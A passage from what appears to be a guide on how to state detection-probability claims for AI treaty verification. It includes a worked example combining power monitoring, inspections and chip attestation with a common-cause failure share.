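- **The violation.** This includes its size, where it takes place and how hard the state tries to hide it. A figure for large declared sites should not stand in for a figure about hidden ones.
- **The period.** The claim should say when the clock starts and stops, and whether it covers one attempt or several.
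- **Each layer's miss rate.** Each needs its source, the false-alarm rate that goes with it and a note of whether it comes from a measurement, a simulation or a guess.
- **The common-cause fraction and its basis.** The claim should say which miss rate β multiplies, or give the probability of the common cause directly. It should also show the result for a much higher β.
- **The alarm rule.** A figure that counts any single alarm as detection does not apply to a verifier that waits for two.

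For the running example, such a claim might read as follows:

> If a state secretly trains a large model on thousands of chips at a declared inference site for four months, the chance that at least one of three layers raises an alarm before training ends is about 99.4%. This assumes that each layer misses 10% of such runs and that 5% of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three. The 10% rate for power monitoring is close to a simulated result, the rate for inspections comes from a worked example, and the rate for chip attestation is a guess. The 5% share is within the range for industrial equipment, but there are no data for treaties. If the state searches for a shared weakness and the share is 25%, the chance of an alarm is about 97.5%.
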